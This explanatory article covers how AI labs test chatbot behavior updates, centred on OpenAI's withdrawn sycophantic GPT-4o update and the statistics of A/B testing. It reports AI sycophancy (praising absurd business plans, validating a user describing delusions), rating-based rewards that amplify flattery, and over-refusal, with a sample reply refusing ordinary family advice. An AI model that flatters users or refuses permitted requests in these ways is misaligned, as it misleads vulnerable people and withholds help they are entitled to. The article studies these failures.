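# How AI labs predict user reactions to changes in model behavior

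## What changes when a lab updates a chatbot's behavior, and what must it predict?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce text of their own. The companies that build these models, known as AI labs, keep changing them after release. Some changes add knowledge or skill. Others, called behavior updates, change the chatbot's tone, how readily it agrees with people, which requests it declines or what it does by default.

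Such updates are frequent and reach many people at once. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users.

Even a small update can have effects the lab didn't intend. OpenAI at one point instructed a ChatGPT model to use people's names less often, and users then complained that the chatbot no longer addressed them by name unless they asked. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected and began rolling out a fix. The mistake harmed no one, but OpenAI had misjudged something about a one-line change in manner, and most behavior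 updates are far more complicated.

### The levers

Most of a chatbot's manner comes from post-training, which follows the model's initial training on a broad range of text. OpenAI describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the lab's scoring systems rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

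The ratings combine several reward signals. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's public document on intended behavior), and whether users like it. The lab chooses the signals and how much each one counts. One common source of a signal is a preference model, a separate model that learns from people's feedback to predict which answers they will prefer. Anthropic says in a post on protecting users' well-being that it defines a good answer partly by feedback from real people and partly by data it generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character.

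A lab can also change a chatbot's behavior by editing its system prompt, without retraining the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such an edit on January 22, 2026, meant to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone.

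A lab can also change a chatbot's behavior by changing which model receives a message. ChatGPT can switch models within a conversation, and in 2025 OpenAI used this to send messages that showed signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. In October 2025 it retrained the faster GPT-5 Instant to handle such messages equally well and began routing them there instead. A change to the router alone could therefore change how ChatGPT replies to a user in distress.

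Labs also choose default settings. ChatGPT users can adjust warmth, emoji use and base style in a menu, but OpenAI picks the starting values. It also picks how long a reasoning model thinks. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The change also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4.

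### Why good changes can add up to a bad one

Labs rarely change one thing at a time. OpenAI tests many small training adjustments independently, then combines them into a single updated model. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too agreeable, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the model's agreeableness.

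Simple arithmetic is enough to produce this effect. Suppose training scores each answer by a weighted sum of signals,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃,

and compares a candid answer with a flattering one. The primary signal, with weight 1, puts the candid answer ahead by 0.3. A team adds a signal from user ratings that favors the flattering answer by 0.5 and gives it a weight of 0.4. That costs the candid answer 0.2, and it still leads by 0.1. Another team, working from the same starting point, adds a different signal that happens to have the same effect; in its test too, the candid answer leads by 0.1. With both signals in place the lead becomes 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, and training now pushes the model toward flattery.

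The numbers are invented, and the effects of real training don't add up so neatly, but the example shows that a reversal can happen even if neither team made a mistake in its own test. The reversal exists only in the combined model, so the lab can see it only in the tests it runs on that model just before release.

Behavior can also spread from one setting to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins to an optional ChatGPT personality named "Nerdy". OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for playful, nerdy style when that personality was on. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many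 mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI explains this as a loop in which the reward favors answers with the verbal tic, some of the model's answers go back into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the model becomes even more likely to produce the tic. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so for that model's use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company used a written instruction instead. Goblins are harmless, but the mechanism isn't specific to them, and agreeableness rewarded in one setting could presumably spread the same way.

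### Sycophancy, warmth and over-refusal

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating users more than the facts or the users' interests support. Warmth is a friendly manner that expresses care. Over-refusal is declining or hedging on requests that the developer's rules allow. All three concern how pleasant a chatbot is to deal with, and they are easy to confuse.

Take a user who writes that her sister has ignored her texts for three days, that the sister is obviously punishing her, and that she wants to know whether to strike her from the wedding guest list. A chatbot might answer in any of these ways:

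| Type of answer | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Warm and honest | "That silence must sting, this close to the wedding. Three quiet days could mean a lot of things, though, and I only have your side. Could you call her before you touch the list?" |
| Warm and sycophantic | "That must sting, this close to the wedding. You're right, she's punishing you, and you deserve people who show up. Take her off the list." |
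| Cold and honest | "Three days without a reply does not establish that she is punishing you. Call her before deciding." |
| Refused | "I can't advise on family disputes. Please speak to a counselor." |

The two honest answers give the same advice and differ only in tone. Tone doesn't determine the advice, since the two warm answers open with nearly the same sentence but advise the user to do opposite things. A reply can also be both cold and sycophantic ("Correct. Remove her."), so a lab can't reduce sycophancy just by making the chatbot less friendly. The refusal counts as over-refusal because no lab's rules forbid ordinary advice about a sister.

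A lab needs a more mechanical test to count sycophancy in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Sycophantic behavior appeared in 9% of roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users argued back and 9% when they did not, so a model can seem candid in its first reply and still give way later.

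Warmth and sycophancy can vary separately, but training may raise or lower them together. Anthropic gave three of its models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and measured how often each model changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but testing showed that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic interprets the scores as a trade-off between friendliness and candor. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of warmth.

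Results also depend on the test. Anthropic also ran an automated audit in which one language model played the user (a "simulated user") for dozens of exchanges and another graded the transcript. All three models, including Opus 4.5, scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy in this audit than the earlier Opus 4.1. It seems that Opus 4.5 seldom became sycophantic in a new conversation, but also seldom stopped once a conversation had become sycophantic.

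### Behavior, reactions and effects

Before releasing an update, a lab wants to know how the new model will behave, how users will react, and whether the update will leave them better or worse off. The lab can observe the model's behavior by reading its answers, and users' reactions by tracking ratings, return visits, complaints and departures. Effects on users' lives mostly happen outside the chat, and the lab learns of them only if a user comes back and mentions them.

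Sharma and colleagues' study gives a reason not to assume that people who like an answer have benefited from it. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave someone with distorted beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts the most common type, severe potential for distorted beliefs, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

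Some users asked Claude to write their messages to partners, relatives or people they hoped to date, and it wrote complete, ready-to-send scripts. The immediate reaction was favorable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Some users then sent the messages. Where the text suggested that a user had acted on such help, approval was below the baseline, and some users wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition." Ratings therefore depend on when users give them, and a lab that collects them before users act on the help will count the behavior as a success.

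False beliefs were worse for forecasting, because a lab that tracked only user reactions would get no warning of the harm. Users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations favorably, even though the apparent consequences in such cases included financial losses and damaged relationships.

This evidence is limited because people who press the rating buttons are not typical users, and the researchers inferred real-world actions from what people typed, without interviewing anyone. The study shows that what users approve of and what benefits them can differ, but it is still unclear how often this happens. The difference can also arise earlier, during training. When Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more disempowerment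 potential.

### How a candidate model reaches the public

In May 2025 OpenAI set out the checks that a new ChatGPT model passed through before release.

Offline evaluations test the model on stored prompts, with no live users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and show whether the model does well on problems the lab has already anticipated. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity used in place of the outcome that matters.

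In expert hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff use the candidate model without a script and look for anything that feels wrong but that no test covers. The testers are model designers who know the Model Spec well, and OpenAI concedes that the work involves taste.

Safety evaluations test whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the May 2025 account, they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, and a bad result could block a launch. OpenAI had used measures of deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress. For its most advanced models, it added red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behavior.

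OpenAI then ran small A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to the old or new version and compare outcomes. Here the outcomes were thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was the only step in the list that measured how ordinary users react. No step followed users to find out whether they were better off, so OpenAI had to infer that from the other results.

Anthropic's public accounts describe many tests but no comparable sequence from candidate to launch. Besides the simulated-user audits, the company tests replies to single messages about suicide and self-harm. Some of these messages are harmless, such as questions about prevention research, and its models refused fewer than one in a thousand of those. It runs these evaluations without Claude's system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies, so the model it tests differs from the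 product people use. Anthropic gets live reactions through early access. Its *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a small group of customers tried Claude Opus 4.6 on real workloads days before release and helped shape the final version. Those customers were checking whether the model was ready for their own products, not how a person seeking advice about a sister would react to it. Anthropic also publishes summaries of pre-release results on its Transparency Hub, with scores for recent models on several types of misleading behavior. None of these accounts mentions an A/B test on ordinary Claude users.

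Google has published more about who approves releases. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases, and the company then expands them in phases across languages and regions and monitors user feedback, usage logs and social media. Google describes its tests in model cards, short public documents that accompany each release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming by specialists outside the development team, and ethics and safety reviews. This card, too, does not describe an A/B test.

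The cards report a score for "tone", but it covers only the tone of the model's refusals. A separate score covers unjustified refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that both were slightly worse than for the previous model, by 0.47 and 0.84 percentage points, and describes the two models as similar. The previous model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, acknowledged slight regressions in tone and said they did not affect overall safety. That statement addresses whether the model was safe to release, but not whether people would find it colder. Google reports that Gemini 3 improved on sycophancy, but the table of safety results in the Gemini 3 Pro card has no figure for it.

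## Why did testing fail to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had gone through the checks described above, and most of the results had looked good.

OpenAI's postmortem of May 2, 2025 is the main source for the dates and training of the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), is the main source for the rival candidates and the internal dissent. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

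### From candidate to rollback

OpenAI had last updated GPT-4o's personality on March 27, with a version known internally as GG. For the next update, according to the Times, engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes. They wanted gains in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

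HH also had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told the Times that HH felt off, that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI then chose to launch, favoring the A/B results over the testers' doubts.

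The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI said the update improved memory and problem-solving and included "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved intelligence and personality. HH was at first available only in ChatGPT (Neowin, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025), so outside developers could not yet test it through OpenAI's programming interface.

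Users began posting examples of the sycophancy almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When another proposed selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

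Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." At least one person who posted an exchange like this was pretending to have delusions, but ChatGPT could not detect the pretense and would presumably have answered a person in real trouble the same way.

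OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and decided on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. By late Tuesday every user had an older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

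### What probably went wrong in training

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a postmortem three days later, OpenAI blamed the combination of changes described earlier. It said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that such ratings can favor agreeable answers. The Times reported that the OpenAI teams that examined what went into HH reached a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

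Small changes in reward can produce large changes in behavior, and the earlier invented example of a candid and a flattering answer can show how large. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a common form of training from human feedback, in which the model maximizes its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty and the lead is the candid answer's advantage in reward, the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of the flattering answer by

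exp(−lead / β).

Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1. The trained model then gives the flattering answer about 5% of the time with the original lead of 0.3, 27% of the time when one added signal reduces the lead to 0.1, and 73% of the time when both signals reduce it to −0.1.

OpenAI has not published the exact objective it used, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that a team counting flattering answers could have noticed a rise after either change alone, before the two together made the model sycophantic.

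It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have used these ratings this way before, and the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe also thought this was the first time. The postmortem does call the signal "additional". But in its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the things it uses to shape its models, without suggesting that this was new. Perhaps OpenAI had used the ratings before but had not fed them so directly into the reward.

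The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator then posted what he said were the old and new prompts. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the old text told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". But Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said system prompts are too blunt to control something as subtle as how a model disagrees, and OpenAI did not rely on the new prompt alone.

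Another possible cause is memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects a stronger effect, because a model that remembers a user knows better which answers will please that user. If he is right, tests that use stored prompts without user history will underestimate sycophancy.

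OpenAI has not published an experiment that retrains HH without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether the flattery disappears. The ratings are a plausible main cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery they explain.

### Why each check passed

OpenAI said HH's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, "generally looked good", but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process. This gap is surprising because OpenAI's own Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring users and encouraging emotional reliance, but had not yet added this work to its release checks. A sycophantic model could therefore reach the final round if it scored well on intelligence and safety.

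The safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, who don't include someone asking for praise of a bad business plan. OpenAI has not published HH's results on the tests about suicide and health.

The two accounts differ most over what the hands-on testers noticed. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and that some felt the model was "slightly off". The Times describes a team that had identified the problem as sycophancy and set up a place to discuss it.

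Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. OpenAI also acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Times's account is specific and comes from three employees, so some people at OpenAI had probably named the problem before the launch.

Every outcome the A/B tests measured can rise when a model flatters people. HH's training had also rewarded it for earning thumbs-up ratings, so a good thumbs-up score in the test was weak evidence of quality.

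The test may still have accurately measured people's first reactions. Goldman writes that ChatGPT's praise felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her her ideas were second-rate. Jang said some users liked the outgoing, emoji-rich personality and others found it cringeworthy. After the public launch, people could also compare screenshots, and praise means less once you know ChatGPT gives it to everyone. A small test in which people see only their own chats would miss that reaction.

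OpenAI was also poorly equipped to notice harm in live conversations. According to the Times, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

The company had also received some warning directly from users. In March, Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails came before HH's release, which suggests that the problem was already building in earlier versions.

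### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI said that the rollback gave users a version with "more balanced responses". That version was GG. Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG as well as HH. They report that OpenAI went back to GG rather than an earlier version because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

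GG probably remained the basis of ChatGPT's default personality for about three months. Between the rollback and the release of GPT-5 in August, OpenAI's release notes list only one further change to GPT-4o, to its instructions for generating images, though the notes may not cover every change.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only about five days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted for months, and the Times did not establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. But the rollback did not end the risk of sycophancy, because the restored version was also sycophantic, though less so.

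### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI made a long list of promises in its two statements. Public evidence is much better for some than for others:

| Promise | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Strong |
| Improve A/B tests | Some: OpenAI has used them to measure sycophancy |
| Let users choose among personalities | Strong |
| Let behavior problems block a launch, even when the metrics look good | No known case |
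| Give hands-on testing more weight | None visible from outside |
| Offer some users an opt-in "alpha" test | Partial |
| Announce even subtle updates and state their known limitations | Mixed |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction in feedback | No published method |

The clearest progress is in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for its next major model, lists lower sycophancy among the main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the launch, quotes the figures. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy both offline and with live users, the two kinds of testing that had missed the problem with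 HH.

OpenAI has also published tests of smaller updates, such as an October change to how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, and OpenAI reports that the update reduced answers that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%.

The promise to block launches is harder to check. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, and explained in the release notes that automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. But it had already deployed that version, less than a week earlier. There is no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch because testers disliked a model's manner, although it might never announce such a decision.

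The closest evidence for the alpha test is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners on real uses of the model. Partners with their own projects are useful testers, but OpenAI seemed to have in mind volunteers from among ordinary ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's communication about changes has improved unevenly. It now announces quite small changes, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe". It listed known limitations for a June 2025 voice update but not for several later changes to tone. It cut thinking time in January 2026 but didn't mention this in the release notes until February 4, when it was correcting part of the cut.

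Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, which he considers a known cause of sycophancy. In July 2025, Georgetown Law also noted that OpenAI had summarized its fixes without giving technical details. The GPT-5 results published the next month partly address that complaint by showing that sycophancy fell, but they don't show whether OpenAI changed how it uses the ratings.

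### A missing test or an overruled warning?

One explanation for the failure is that OpenAI lacked the right measurement. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (Jessica, 2025), a post on a statistics blog, treats the episode as a blind spot in evaluation. According to the Times, OpenAI's main conclusion was similar: it urgently needed sycophancy tests. This view is persuasive because the testers had only a feeling to set against the data cited by people who favored HH. A test showing that HH praised bad plans far more often than GG would have given the testers data of their own.

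But a test only helps if a bad result can stop a launch. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what the tests would have shown. OpenAI would also have needed to decide in advance how much sycophancy was too much, and whether better coding or higher user ratings could make up for it.

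The rival explanation is that OpenAI received a warning and overruled it for the sake of growth. The evidence that it overruled a warning is very different from the evidence that it did so for growth. OpenAI admits that it overruled a warning. It launched because of positive signals from users and later called this "the wrong call". Willison considers this the biggest mistake of the episode, and Mowshowitz would go further and give testers a veto.

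The evidence that growth was the motive is circumstantial. The Times reported that by April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Georgetown Law, citing the Financial Times, says that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that month. These facts are consistent with a rush to grow, but they don't show why OpenAI approved HH.

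OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who believed that could have approved HH in good faith. A company can also favor growth without intending to, and *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test has this effect.

Internal documents could settle the question of motive. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including sycophancy, engagement and retention, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states filed lawsuits in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and that this encouraged people to spend more time with it. The allegations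 are about ChatGPT in general, and no court has yet ruled on them.

OpenAI's decision to restore GG is probably the best evidence that a missing test doesn't fully explain the failure. By then OpenAI knew about the sycophancy, and Altman had said publicly that more than one update had it. The company still chose GG because of its other strengths. That may have been reasonable in an emergency, since GG was less sycophantic than HH and users would have lost real improvements if OpenAI had gone back further. But OpenAI still had to decide how much sycophancy to accept, and a better test could only have informed that decision.

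## What can an A/B test show before release, and what does it miss?

Of the release checks OpenAI listed in May 2025, only the A/B test measured how ordinary users reacted, and HH, the sycophantic update, did well on it. Labs still have good reason to run these tests, because people are bad at guessing which changes will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues ran experiments for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and much of what they learned also applies to chatbots.

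### What a random comparison shows

In an A/B test, a lab randomly assigns each user to group A, which keeps the old version of its chatbot, or group B, which gets the new one, for the whole test. If users chose for themselves, the groups would differ from the start, since keen users are more likely to switch. Large random groups will be nearly alike in age, mood, illness and everything else, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the cause is the version.

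An A/B test could help show whether a chatbot contributes to users' mental health crises. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how many users in crisis would have become ill anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Random assignment would put about the same number of people who would have become ill anyway in each group, so extra crises in one group would suggest that the model contributed to them.

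The basic result is the difference between the two groups' averages:

d = x̄_B − x̄_A.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person gave a thumbs-up, the average is just the share who did. A different random split would have given a slightly different d, and the standard error measures how much d typically varies for this reason. If a share p of users would say yes and each group has n users,

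SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n).

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good versions will differ by that much only 5% of the time. But a test can also overlook a real difference. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, bad luck will push the estimate below the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% "power"), the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting the smallest difference the lab cares about, δ, equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

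n ≈ 16·p(1 − p)/δ² users per group.

### How many users a test needs

If the thumbs-up rate is 50%, a lab needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 users per group to detect a change of one percentage point. To detect a change of half a point, it needs 160,000, because the size of the change is squared in the denominator.

The lab needs 40,000 different people in each group to rate something, because it learns less from many ratings by one person than from the same number by different people. If only one user in fifty presses a rating button during the test, the lab needs 2 million users per group. The new version may also change who rates, and then the raters in the two groups are no longer comparable.

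Rare harms take far larger groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect a 20% relative rise, to 0.084%, a lab needs

n ≈ 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00014² ≈ 571,000 users per group.

In groups of that size, about 400 people on the old version and 480 on the new one would show such signs.

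A very large service has enough users for this. One percent of 500 million weekly users is 5 million people, enough to run the comparison four times. But a test of any size misses harms that the lab doesn't measure, and in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

Nobody can read millions of chats, so the lab needs a classifier, a program that flags conversations with possible signs of a crisis. The classifier will miss some real cases and flag some people who are fine. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if one person in 10,000 is ill.

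Suppose the classifier catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 0.156% of users on the old version, and nearly two-thirds of those flags are false alarms. If real cases then rise by 20%, the number of flagged users rises by only 7%, so the lab needs about 2 million users per group to detect the increase, instead of 571,000.

Adding more users can compensate for errors that occur at the same rate in both groups, but not for errors whose rate differs between them. If the classifier reads the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, a more effusive model could set off more false alarms. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.111% would look the same as the 20% rise in real cases. A warmer chatbot might also lead people to mention troubles they would otherwise have kept private, which would raise the count even if no one became more ill.

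Clinicians could check a sample from each group without knowing which version produced it, but their judgments vary too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

### When an update affects only some people

An average over all users can hide a large effect on a few of them. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. Studies suggest that people prone to such thinking could make up 5–15% of the population.

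Suppose an update raises the share of people who sleep badly from 50% to 51% among a vulnerable 5% of users, and doesn't affect anyone else. To detect this change by looking only at vulnerable users, a lab needs 40,000 of them in each group, so each group must have 800,000 users in total. If the lab looks only at the average across all users, the change is just 0.05 percentage points, and detecting it requires 16 million users per group.

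The more efficient test requires the lab to know beforehand who is vulnerable. If the lab instead picks people by what they do during the test, such as chatting for hours, the new version will influence who counts as vulnerable, and the comparison is no longer random.

An A/B test can also miss benefits to a minority of users. In 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short notes about warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses from the default model improved by 39% on difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference for or against the change, so a lab that chose updates only by user preference would have had no reason to adopt it.

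### Picking the best of several candidates

OpenAI gave users several versions of its April 2025 update, and the version called HH did best. Choosing the best performer from several versions makes it look better than it is.

If five candidates are equally good, their scores will still differ by chance. On average, the highest score will be 1.16 standard errors (of a single candidate's score) above the true value. With 40,000 raters per candidate and a thumbs-up rate of 50%, that is about 0.29 percentage points. Testing five candidates also raises the chance that at least one will seem significantly better than an equally good old version, from 2.5% for a single candidate to about 10%.

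The lab can correct for luck by testing the winner again on new users and relying only on the second result, but this doesn't correct for flattery. If the five candidates are equally useful but flatter users to different degrees, and this alone spreads their true thumbs-up rates with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is about 1.16 points. With ten candidates, it is 1.54 points. That lead will appear again in every new test, because users really do give the more flattering version more thumbs-up.

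Training on the same kind of feedback adds to the problem. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data about which of two answers users preferred. ChatGPT showed users these comparisons millions of times a day. OpenAI also used similar comparisons to calculate an internal "win rate", so the model was trained on the same kind of preferences that the win rate measured.

Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two models. Some employees warned that overusing such feedback could make the model unsafe. These versions may have partly deserved their popularity, since people can reasonably prefer a clearer answer even if its science is no better. But a win rate can't separate a preference for clarity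 from a preference for flattery.

### Reactions that change over time

Web experiments are often short. Bing, for example, described tests that gave a new version to about 10% of users for two weeks. At first, people may like a change because it is new (a novelty effect) or dislike it because they are used to the old version (a primacy effect). A short test might therefore overestimate how much users will like a chatty new personality, or underestimate how much they will like a plainer one.

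Kohavi and colleagues describe a change to Microsoft's MSN home page that made the link to Hotmail open in a new tab. Users were probably surprised and clicked the link several times. The effect later shrank but remained positive.

They also warn against mistaking early noise for such effects. When a change has no effect, the first day's result still has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the full three weeks. In one test, both groups got the same version, yet the measured difference seemed to climb steadily for four days. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which novelty or primacy turned a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. A team whose update scores badly therefore shouldn't assume that users will come to like it.

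It is less clear how far this reassurance applies to chatbots. Unlike a search page, a chatbot can praise its users for weeks, and people may need time to tire of the praise or start depending on it.

One way to check for a novelty effect is to look only at new users, who have no habits from the old version. In a chatbot test, this shows how newcomers react to a personality, but it leaves out people who are attached to the old one, who may react most strongly.

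Running a test for longer doesn't always make it more precise. Bing found that its estimates of visits per user barely improved in precision over a month, because the variation between users grew along with the sample. To measure return visits well, a lab may need to include more users rather than extend the test.

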